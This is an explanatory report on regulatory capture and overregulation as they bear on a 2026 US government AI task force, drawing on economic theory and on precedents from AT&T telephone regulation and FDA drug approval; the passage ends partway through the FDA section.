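# Regulatory capture and overregulation concerns in government AI task forces, with precedents from telephone, drug and internet policy

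## What regulatory capture and overregulation mean, and how each is shown

President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior US officials, in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its charter requires the group to plan for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's efforts shift rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Overregulation means rules that do more harm, including lost innovation and competition, than they prevent.

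People readily allege regulatory capture and overregulation, often about the same proposal. If a government considers requiring a licence before anyone can sell an AI model, a startup founder may call the licence overregulation and also suspect that the largest companies asked for it. If the government then drops the idea, a consumer group may attribute that decision to capture. Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about what evidence would settle such accusations.

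### Regulation as something an industry acquires

For much of the twentieth century, economists mostly treated regulation as a way for the government to protect the public from market failures such as monopoly or hidden danger. The Chicago economist George Stigler came to doubt this while studying electric utilities with Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumers' prices (ProMarket, 2022). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

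Stigler's argument starts from the one resource that the state has and companies don't, the power to coerce. An industry can ask the state to use this power to fund cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or enforce fixed prices. Cash looks the most attractive, but it draws in newcomers who claim a share of it. A barrier to entry keeps the gain among established companies. Such a barrier is a cost or rule that new competitors must overcome and that established companies have already met or can bear more easily. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

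Voters put up with this because the costs are spread across so many people. Stigler estimated that US oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, but no single household lost enough to make it worth studying the quotas, let alone organizing against them. The refiners had good reason to do both, and they could offer politicians votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group organizes more successfully than a scattered one.

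Stigler's best test used state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He compared the limits in all 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the average length of a railroad haul and the quality of the roads. Limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks competed with them less) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. There is no obvious engineering reason for this difference. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave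 much weaker results, which Stigler described as not robust.

Stigler's theory differs a little from the version that circulates now. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article. Stigler also did not claim that the biggest companies always win. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. In his account, the winners are incumbents, companies already established in a market, whatever their size. His famous sentence about industry acquiring regulation claims more than his two tests could support, and a retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

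Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, repaired part of this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In Peltzman's model an official sets a price so as to win as much political support as possible. Support, M, falls as the price p rises, because consumers vote, and grows as the industry's profit π rises, because the industry rewards its friends. The official keeps raising the price until the support lost among consumers just equals the support gained from the industry:

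M_p + M_π × (dπ/dp) = 0

Here M_p is the change in support from a slightly higher price, which is negative, and M_π is the change from slightly higher profit, which is positive. The equation can hold only if dπ/dp is positive, meaning that a still higher price would bring the industry more profit. So the official sets the price below what a monopolist would choose, and the industry gets some of what it wants but never all of it. Peltzman expected regulation to lean towards producers in a slump and towards consumers in a boom. A casual charge of capture is therefore harder to sustain, because ordinary politics would produce some benefit to the industry anyway.

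Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the question of who publicly supports a rule. His essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day each week, and the two groups never had to meet. People usually cite Yandle to expose the commercial interests behind a rule, but the bootleggers' profit does not settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

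### Money, information and culture

Companies can influence officials through money, jobs and threats. They give to the campaigns of legislators, who then pressure agencies, and some agencies depend on fees from the companies they oversee. People also move between government posts and the industry those posts oversee, a pattern called the revolving door. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), cites a count of 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. An official who wants no favors may still back off from a company that can sue or complain to Congress.

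Information capture, which requires no money, occurs when officials depend on the regulated industry for the facts and expertise they use to make decisions. A company knows its own product better than any agency does, and an agency without the staff to check what it hears may adopt the company's account in good faith. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a version caused by too much information. US agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit, and neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter it. Participants therefore err on the side of submitting too much, which gives an advantage to whoever can afford to produce and argue over the most technical material.

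Kwak focuses on cultural capture, in which officials take on an industry's outlook through shared background, status and contact, without any bribe or job offer. He argues that regulators more readily accept positions from people they identify with, look up to or know socially. His evidence comes largely from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labeled some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. His evidence from the field is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, for example, staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank, where a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the bank's regular government regulator.

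None of this proves that culture changed a particular decision. Kwak (2016) fully conceded this in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that any regulatory decision has too many possible causes and that nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. Researchers have begun to work on the measurement problem. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, proposes 33 behavioral signs that an observer could look for, but most of the measuring has yet to be done.

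It matters which route capture takes, because a remedy for one can leave the others open. A two-year ban on taking industry jobs after leaving government does not help an agency that cannot test a product itself. Hiring experts from industry fills that gap in knowledge but may also bring in the industry's outlook.

### Too many rules or too few

Stigler had in mind industries that wanted more regulation because rules kept rivals out. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, eds., 2014) argues that the more plausible cases of recent decades involve "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or removed, or make sure that nobody enforces them. One of its examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised.

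Kwak describes a case from the same period, in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the suit, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that left Citibank bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business because those rules suited it. Twenty-five states sided with Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

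Capture and overregulation can occur together or separately. A licence that incumbents designed to shut out newcomers is an instance of both. A burdensome rule that the whole industry fought is overregulation without capture, and a safety rule that lobbyists made ineffective is capture without overregulation. If a body has orders to prevent both, issuing fewer rules helps against overregulation and barriers to entry, but where the danger is corrosive capture, fewer rules may be what the industry wanted.

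Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by how much damage it does. Capture is weak when industry influence has reduced the benefit of a rule but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, or with a completely new one. Only strong capture makes a case for abolishing a rule, and the studies in their book, which range from drug approval to transport, mostly found weak capture. Stigler and many who followed him went straight from finding industry influence to recommending deregulation, without asking how much damage the influence did.

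### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss think that critics diagnose capture far too often. Their standard of proof has three parts. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

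Much of the classic evidence for regulatory capture doesn't prove that it happened. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission.

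Inferring capture from who gained is no safer. After large textile companies had met a federal limit on cotton dust in their mills, they stopped asking for changes to it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but rules also survive through inertia, because the US political system makes any law hard to change, or because the public likes them. More generally, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the nearest thing to a fully proven American case of capture, but even there they are unsure whether anyone has shown that the airlines' own actions caused the policy.

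By the same reasoning, large companies' support for an AI rule does not prove that the rule is a product of capture, although this is a very common argument. Suppose the biggest developers endorse a rule that requires safety tests before release. They may hope that the cost will drive smaller rivals out of business. It is equally possible that they already run such tests, expect a harsher law if this one fails, or fear that a careless competitor's accident will discredit the whole industry. Their endorsement is evidence of action by the industry, which is part of the third requirement, but it does not show what the public interest required or whether the rule departs from it. Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Better evidence would be, for example, a clause that was added between two drafts after a company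 asked for it and that burdens rivals without making anyone safer.

The standard will miss real cases, as its inventors admit. The first requirement is already hard to meet. Kwak grants that in *Smiley* one could argue in good faith that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits would make credit cheaper for everybody. He adds that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, since a sensible policy can fail through bad luck. Cultural capture may also involve no plan by the industry, and then it fails the test of intent however much it biases policy. The standard seems right for judging a named agency or company, but it is too slow to guide prevention. Governments bar officials from owning shares in the companies they oversee without first proving that any official was corrupt, and the same reasoning applies to the other routes of influence.

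### The two errors a regulator can make

A claim of overregulation also needs a benchmark. A regulator who decides what may be sold can err by allowing a harmful product or by blocking a good one. With the same information, the regulator can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. A stricter test, for example, blocks more harmful products but also more good ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires better information, such as results from a more accurate test.

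The harm from allowing a bad product is much easier to see than the harm from blocking a good one. Victims of a harmful product can be identified. They have doctors and lawyers, journalists interview them, and a legislature may summon the official who approved it. When a regulator blocks a good product, most of the people it would have helped never learn that it could have existed, so they stay ill or keep paying more and blame no one. The loss is hardest to see when a rule discourages a company before it has built anything, because there is not even a rejected application to count. An official who wants to keep a career will therefore lean towards refusal, even without pressure from industry.

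Researchers have to estimate this hidden loss indirectly, by comparing countries with different rules or the years before and after a change, as Peltzman tried to do for medicines in 1973. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The benefits of a rule that works are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt without it. A fair charge of overregulation has to include rough estimates of both the harm prevented and the products lost, and it has to compare the rule with a realistic alternative, which is seldom no rule at all.

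### Who bears a fixed cost

A rule can reduce competition. As an illustration, suppose a rule requires every developer of a product to spend $2 million a year on tests, records and lawyers. This compliance cost is about the same for a small company as for a large one. Now suppose lawmakers exempt every company with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
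|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $100 million | 2% | nothing |
| $10 million | 20% | nothing |

Without the exemption, the smallest company gives up a fifth of its revenue and the largest gives up a negligible share. Real rules have had similar effects. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later accepted that some rules improve health or safety on balance, but held that they can still hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither effect shows capture by itself, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue no matter who wrote the rule.

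The threshold removes that burden. It also makes a charge of entry-barrier capture less convincing, because a large company that backs the exemption is agreeing to bear a cost that its small rivals escape. Whether the exemption is sensible depends on how much harm a small company can do. Suppose the tests cost each company $2 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident would cost the public $1 billion, the tests prevent $5 million of expected harm per company per year, so they are worth requiring of a company of any size. If a small company's worst accident would cost $100 million, the tests prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, and the exemption is sensible. The tests break even when an accident would cost $400 million.

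Revenue shows what a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to the damage the company can do when a small team can build something dangerous. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large accident, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less. Lawmakers can base the threshold on hazard instead, or keep the duty for all companies and have the government pay for small companies' tests. Measuring hazard requires officials who understand the technology, which brings back the problem of information capture, and a subsidy requires a budget.

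### Influence at the advisory stage

A task force is a temporary government body that studies a problem, coordinates agencies or recommends policy. It usually cannot make binding rules, grant licences or fine anyone, so it needs a legislature to pass a law or an agency to use its existing powers. The Super Intelligence Force fits this description so far. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group agreed at its first official meeting to commission a report on AI risk and, by the White House's account, discussed no new laws or rules.

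A company can benefit from capturing such a body because people choose the options at the advisory stage. A task force decides which dangers to list, whom to consult and where a threshold might be set, and later decision-makers often start from its draft. In the example above, a threshold of $5 million instead of $500 million would bring the smallest company back under the full 20% burden, and a change like that can look like a technicality in an early memo. Omissions matter as much, because a company that persuades a task force not to propose independent testing may never have to fight the idea in Congress.

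Outsiders also see less at the advice stage. A US agency issuing a binding rule must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer the important ones, and a court can strike the rule down. None of these checks applies to advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many outside advisory bodies to be balanced in viewpoint and open to the public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, who can still meet companies privately.

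This makes the three-part standard harder to apply to a task force than to an agency. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture appears as a departure from their purpose. But a task force created by presidential order may not be based on a statute. An investigator then has to work from its charter, successive drafts of its advice, the companies' submissions and any record of who met whom that the government kept and releases. Even a captured report may have no effect if no agency or legislature acts on its advice.

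## Telephone regulation in the United States, 1913 to 1996

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) served about four fifths of US telephones and carried nearly all long-distance calls. Regulators limited its prices and kept competitors out. AT&T welcomed this arrangement and for decades defended part of it on safety grounds.

### A monopoly in exchange for regulation

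After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies built telephone networks. By 1907 they operated about half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Rival local networks often did not connect with each other, so a shop might need two telephones to take calls from all its customers. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, argued that the country needed a single telephone system and that its owner should accept public regulation in place of competition.

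In 1913, under antitrust pressure from the Justice Department, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised the attorney general in a letter that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and not buy competing telephone companies if federal regulators objected. This Kingsbury Commitment removed the antitrust threat, but local monopolies kept spreading. AT&T and the independents divided up territory, and in 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, no company competed with AT&T for customers in the same area after 1945.

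The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate interstate service. Companies needed the FCC's permission to build interstate lines and had to file their prices and terms, called tariffs, with the agency. Regulators generally let a company charge enough to cover its costs plus an approved return on its investment. The Act's stated aim was to give everyone, as far as possible, "rapid, efficient, Nation-wide" service at reasonable charges.

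The system achieved a good deal of this. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 37% in 1940 to about 90% in 1970. In the early 1970s, the average US manufacturing worker worked about 26 hours a year to pay for telephone service, the fewest among 15 industrial countries in a government survey. AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance calls, and regulators used the surplus to hold down the price of local service. A single company could also plan the whole network and take responsibility for any fault. It is harder to say how much the monopoly contributed to these results. Incomes were rising anyway, and most of the other countries in the survey had telephone monopolies too, so the comparison does not show how competing companies would have done.

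### How a safety argument kept rivals out

AT&T leased telephones to its customers and banned "foreign attachments", devices that the telephone company had not supplied. It argued that a badly made device could harm the network. Faulty equipment can indeed put a dangerous voltage on a line that a repair worker touches, or send a signal strong enough to interfere with other people's calls. But the ban also covered harmless devices, and AT&T's subsidiary, Western Electric, made the equipment that customers had to lease.

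The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 about AT&T's ban on the device. The FCC took until 1955 to rule for AT&T, finding that the cup damaged the service by making speech harder to understand at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed this in 1956. The judges noted that callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that a customer had a right to use a telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T then allowed such cups but went on banning devices that linked its network to other equipment.

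Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that passed sound to and from a two-way radio. It let someone on a ranch or an oil field talk to a caller on the telephone network, and it needed no wired connection to the telephone line. When telephone companies threatened to cut off his customers, Carter sued. According to the History of Computer Communications, a federal court in Texas referred the tariff question to the FCC in February 1966. In June 1968 the FCC struck down the tariff's ban on devices made by others. Telephone companies could still block devices that caused harm and could propose reasonable standards, but they could no longer exclude a device just because another company had made it.

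AT&T responded with new tariffs that let customers connect their own equipment electrically, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. Equipment leased from AT&T needed no such device, so only rivals' customers had to pay the extra cost. The FCC (1968) let the tariffs take effect, over the dissent of Commissioner Nicholas Johnson. A technical panel of the National Academies then studied how customers' equipment could connect safely. It warned that the telephone companies' charges for connecting devices could have a significant effect, but it did not evaluate them. Those charges turned a safety measure into a barrier to entry, which a purely technical review would have missed.

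The FCC eventually dealt with the real hazard through a technical standard that judged devices by whether they were dangerous, rather than by who made them, as the ban had. In 1975 it adopted a registration program, which survived a court challenge in 1977, with published limits on such things as voltage and signal strength. Any manufacturer whose product passed the tests could sell it with a standard plug, and the customer needed no protective device. Many companies went on to sell answering machines, fax machines and modems, and the damage to the network that AT&T had predicted did not occur.

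### President Johnson's task force on communications

In August 1967, while the Carterfone case was before the FCC, President Lyndon Johnson set up a Task Force on Communications Policy to make a comprehensive study of the field. Its members, listed in the Bureau of the Budget's *Telecommunications Task Force Report* (1968), were all federal officials from 15 departments and agencies, including Defense, Justice, Commerce and NASA, and the FCC's chairman joined them ex officio. Eugene Rostow, an under secretary of state and former Yale law professor, led the group. According to Will's *Telecommunications Structure and Management in the Executive Branch of Government, 1900-1970*, a White House lawyer who helped write Johnson's message believed that the president chose Rostow because he came from outside communications.

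Economists and lawyers made up much of the staff, whereas the government's existing telecommunications offices employed mostly engineers. Will thinks this shaped the results, because engineers tended to see the network as one system that a regulated monopoly could run efficiently, while economists were more willing to favor competition. Richard Posner, later a well-known judge and scholar of law and economics, was the general counsel. William Baxter of Stanford, who negotiated AT&T's break-up for the government 14 years later, was an outside consultant.

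The task force heard a lot from industry but did not let companies edit its conclusions. Eight of the 13 members of an engineering panel that advised it worked for companies, including a vice president of AT&T and executives from IBM, RCA and Motorola. A lobbyist for the telephone and telegraph company ITT complained to the White House that the staff had talked to companies often in the early phase, then largely left them out of the final stages and never asked for comments on the conclusions. Keeping companies out of the final stages is a simple protection against capture at the advisory stage, but it also removes a chance for them to catch errors, and Nixon's aides later noted that the staff had included few telecommunications experts.

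The final report, which Rostow delivered in December 1968, recommended competition in private lines and customer equipment but monopoly in ordinary telephone service. New companies would be free to sell private lines, which connect a customer's own offices, and to link them with other private networks. AT&T could cut its prices in response, but only down to a minimum that took account of its long-run costs. Customers could attach their own equipment to the public network if it met published standards, with protective devices where necessary. For ordinary calls, one company in each area would keep control of switching and local lines, because a second network would duplicate costs and might make service less reliable. The task force also wanted to merge US international cables and satellite links into a single company.

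Officials disagreed over even this much competition. The task force's vice chairman, General James O'Connell, dissented, calling the recommendations "ad hoc experiments with contrived competition" and a serious threat to the public telephone network. The budget director, Charles Zwick, thought the report would be more effective without the chapters on telephone competition and television. Rostow kept both chapters, and Johnson never released the report.

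In March 1969, after Richard Nixon had become president, O'Connell asked AT&T's vice president for government communications, Benjamin Oliver, whether the White House should publish the report. Oliver sent a three-page memo opposing publication, which O'Connell forwarded to Nixon's staff. Oliver described the industry as financially sound and innovative, and argued that publication would lend weight to exaggerated problems and stir up needless controversy. He recommended that the administration instead hold an informal review with companies, unions and others. This would have moved the discussion from a public document to private meetings, where AT&T was well placed. White House staff met AT&T and about a dozen other companies and trade groups that spring.

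The White House published the report on May 20, 1969, against AT&T's wishes, while telling Congress that it "in no way endorses" the recommendations. Copies had already leaked, and a House subcommittee had demanded the report. One argument for release in a White House memo was that people were accusing the administration of hiding something to protect AT&T. AT&T may not have been the reason for Johnson's earlier silence. Clay Whitehead, the Nixon aide who looked into it, concluded that Johnson, whose family owned a television station, had objected mainly to the television chapter, which favored cable.

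The Rostow report's clearest effect was on how the government organized its own telecommunications work. The President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization's *Federal Communications Organization* (1969) records that a separate budget office study endorsed most of the report's proposals in this area, especially a new executive office for telecommunications. Nixon created one in 1970 under Whitehead, and in 1978 many of its duties passed to the Commerce Department, where NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, now carries them out. The report's effect on competition is harder to trace. The FCC had decided Carterfone six months before Rostow finished. It moved towards competition in private lines soon after the report came out, but that does not show that the report was the reason.

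### MCI and the break-up of AT&T

MCI, a small company that wanted to link Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio, applied to the FCC in 1963 for permission to sell private lines at lower prices than AT&T's. AT&T objected that newcomers would take only the busy, profitable routes and leave it with the expensive ones. The FCC approved the application by four votes to three in August 1969, and in 1971 it opened the private-line business to other companies. MCI still had trouble buying equipment. According to *Policy Directions for the Future*, an essay written from MCI's side, AT&T's local companies gave Western Electric about 80% of the country's orders for network equipment, and MCI found almost no US suppliers for much of what it needed.

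MCI then went further than the FCC had intended. Customers of its Execunet service could dial a local number, enter a code and call any telephone in a distant city that MCI served. This was ordinary long-distance service, the source of the surplus that kept local rates low. AT&T complained in 1975, and the FCC ordered MCI to stop. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned the order because the FCC had never determined that the public interest required a monopoly in long distance. The judges remarked that AT&T was not entitled to a monopoly just because it had offered the service first. The FCC next ruled that AT&T did not have to connect its local networks to Execunet, but the same court overturned that ruling in 1978.

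In 1976 AT&T and the independent telephone companies also lobbied Congress for the Consumer Communications Reform Act, which would have declared long-distance competition contrary to the public interest and given the states control over attachments. Well over a hundred members of Congress sponsored versions of this "Bell bill", but it never came to a vote in either chamber.

By then the Justice Department was suing AT&T for monopolizing the industry. In January 1982 Baxter, now head of the department's antitrust division, settled with the company. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies in 1984, and kept long distance and manufacturing. The settlement barred the regional companies from those two businesses and from information services. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also opened local service to competition by stopping states from granting exclusive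 franchises and requiring the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. It let the regional companies sell long-distance service to their own local customers once they had met a 14-point checklist for opening their markets.

AT&T's defenders warned that competition would destroy the subsidy for local service and that poor households would lose their telephones. They were partly right about prices, since the basic monthly rate doubled in the 1980s, rising faster than inflation. But the share of households with a telephone rose from about 91% in 1983 to about 94% in 1996, helped by targeted discounts for poor families. Universal service evidently did not depend on a monopoly by then, though it may have in 1934.

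### What delay cost consumers

In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the MIT economist Hausman estimated what consumers lost when regulation delayed voice mail and mobile telephones. The loss is the difference between what people would have been willing to pay for a service and what they would have paid. To measure it, he first estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. He used prices and subscriptions from 18 states for voice mail and from the 30 largest metropolitan areas for mobile service.

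His cautious version assumes that demand falls along a straight line as the price rises. If people buy a quantity q at price p, the price must then rise by p/ε before nobody buys. The consumers' gain is the triangle between that line and the actual price:

gain = ½ × q × (p/ε)

Voice mail cost about $8 a month, and its price elasticity of demand was 1.61. On a straight-line demand curve, a price increase of about $5 would therefore eliminate demand. For 16 million subscribers, the consumer gain is ½ × 16 million × $5 × 12 months, or $480 million a year. Hausman's main estimates are higher because they use a curve on which some customers would pay far more than the going price.

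| | Voice mail | Mobile telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Yearly gain, straight line | $0.48 billion | $24.2 billion |
| Yearly gain, main estimate | $1.27 billion | $49.8 billion |
| Length of delay | 5 to 7 years | 7 to 10 years |
| Loss in one year of delay | $1.0 to $1.3 billion (1988) | $17 to $50 billion (1983) |

The economist Ariel Pakes, in a comment published with the paper, accepted the lower figures but not the statistics behind the higher ones. Nobody has observed demand at prices high enough to nearly eliminate it, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve. For mobile telephones, the full curve gives an infinite gain, and Hausman had to cut it off at 1985 prices. Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, objected to Hausman's hypothetical history. Hausman's two lower figures for 1983 assume that mobile service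 would have cost 50% more than in 1994, but a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991. Few people would have paid the 1983 price, so even these figures are probably well above the true loss. Both men had an interest in the dispute, Rosston as an FCC official and Hausman as a past witness for the local telephone companies in an FCC proceeding.

The FCC delayed both voice mail and mobile service while trying to restrain AT&T, the incumbent. AT&T asked in 1981 to offer voice mail as part of its local service. The FCC refused, fearing that AT&T would shift the costs onto customers of its regulated monopoly, and the break-up settlement then banned the local companies from offering it until 1988. Hausman put the possible harm from such cost-shifting at under $100,000 and found that the FCC had never compared it with the cost of delay. With mobile service, the FCC spent years deciding whether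 AT&T should have the only licence in each city, share the market or stay out of it, while would-be competitors lobbied to exclude the company. Rosston pointed out that the FCC's 1974 and 1975 plans would have created a single operator, and that the delay ended with two. Both cases were overregulation, and they hurt AT&T as well as consumers, who waited longer for the services.

Later evidence suggests that ordinary price regulation slowed new services too. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, compared the old system, which tied profits to investment, with the lighter one that replaced it. Under the lighter system, the telephone company created services at three times the old rate, and approval delays almost disappeared.

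### Whether AT&T captured the FCC

The ban on attachments comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The 1934 Act's benchmark for the public interest includes efficient service and reasonable charges, and forbidding a clip-on cup helped with neither. AT&T wrote the ban and defended it before the FCC for years, and its subsidiary gained from it. The proof is incomplete because it doesn't establish why the FCC agreed. Any company may argue its case before a regulator, and the commissioners may have sincerely trusted AT&T's engineers. That would be information capture, which is plausible because the Rostow task force found that the FCC lacked the staff and money to do its job properly.

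The charge of regulatory capture is weaker after 1968. The GAO, Congress's audit office, credited the FCC, "supported by the courts", with the decisions that let competitors sell equipment and interstate service. The FCC sided with AT&T in the Execunet case, but protecting cheap local service was a legitimate aim, and the court faulted the agency for failing to examine the question. The 1976 bill clearly shows what AT&T wanted, but Congress did not pass it.

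Where capture occurred, it was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public still got widespread and fairly cheap service. Abolishing regulation would have been a poor remedy, because AT&T could then have refused to connect MCI's calls or other companies' devices, much as it had refused to connect the independents before 1913. Telephone competition required government orders to connect rivals, a public technical standard and an antitrust suit.

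## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they may sell a medicine in the United States, a form of regulation called licensing. Economists have estimated its costs for more than fifty years. Critics have accused the agency both of blocking useful drugs and of giving in to drug companies, and senators heard both charges in 1974.

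### Thalidomide and proof that a drug works

Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within a fixed time. The company did not have to show that the drug worked. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on companies that, in his view, sold slight variants of old drugs at high prices by exaggerating their benefits. His bill might well have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe.

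Thalidomide never went on sale in the US, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, considered the tests inadequate. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients without having to say that the drug was experimental. American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

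Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. Since then a new drug has had to go through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for trials on people. The FDA can order changes or stop the trials at any point.
2. Trials on people normally run in three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.
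3. The company applies for approval with "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug does what its label claims.
4. FDA staff review the evidence, often with advice from outside experts. The company can't sell the drug until the agency says yes, however long that takes.

The amount of evidence drug makers sent the FDA grew enormously. Seidman cites Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages about a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages about a new anesthetic in 1968.

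### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Peltzman (1973) asked in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* whether consumers had gained from the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient in 1951–62, but only 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have appeared under the old law, Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. He related the number of new drugs in each year from 1948 to 1962 to earlier prescription sales, earlier spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He then used this relationship to estimate that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the amendments.

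Losing 25 new drugs a year would have done harm only if the drugs were useful, so Peltzman estimated what new drugs were worth to the people who bought them. He used the same triangle that Hausman later used for voice mail (half the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy, times the quantity). He measured prices relative to older drugs of the same type, and quantity as the new drugs' share of sales.

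| | New drugs before the amendments | New drugs after |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which nobody would buy (older drugs = 1) | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| Actual price | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| New drugs' share of prescriptions for their type | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Total yearly sales of those types of drug | $1.22 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Consumers' yearly gain | $51.9 million | $9.9 million |

The difference is $42 million a year for a single year's new drugs. Doctors would have kept prescribing those drugs for a long time, and a permanent gain of $42 million a year has a present value of $420 million at a 10% discount rate. Consumers lost about this much again with each further year of missing drugs.

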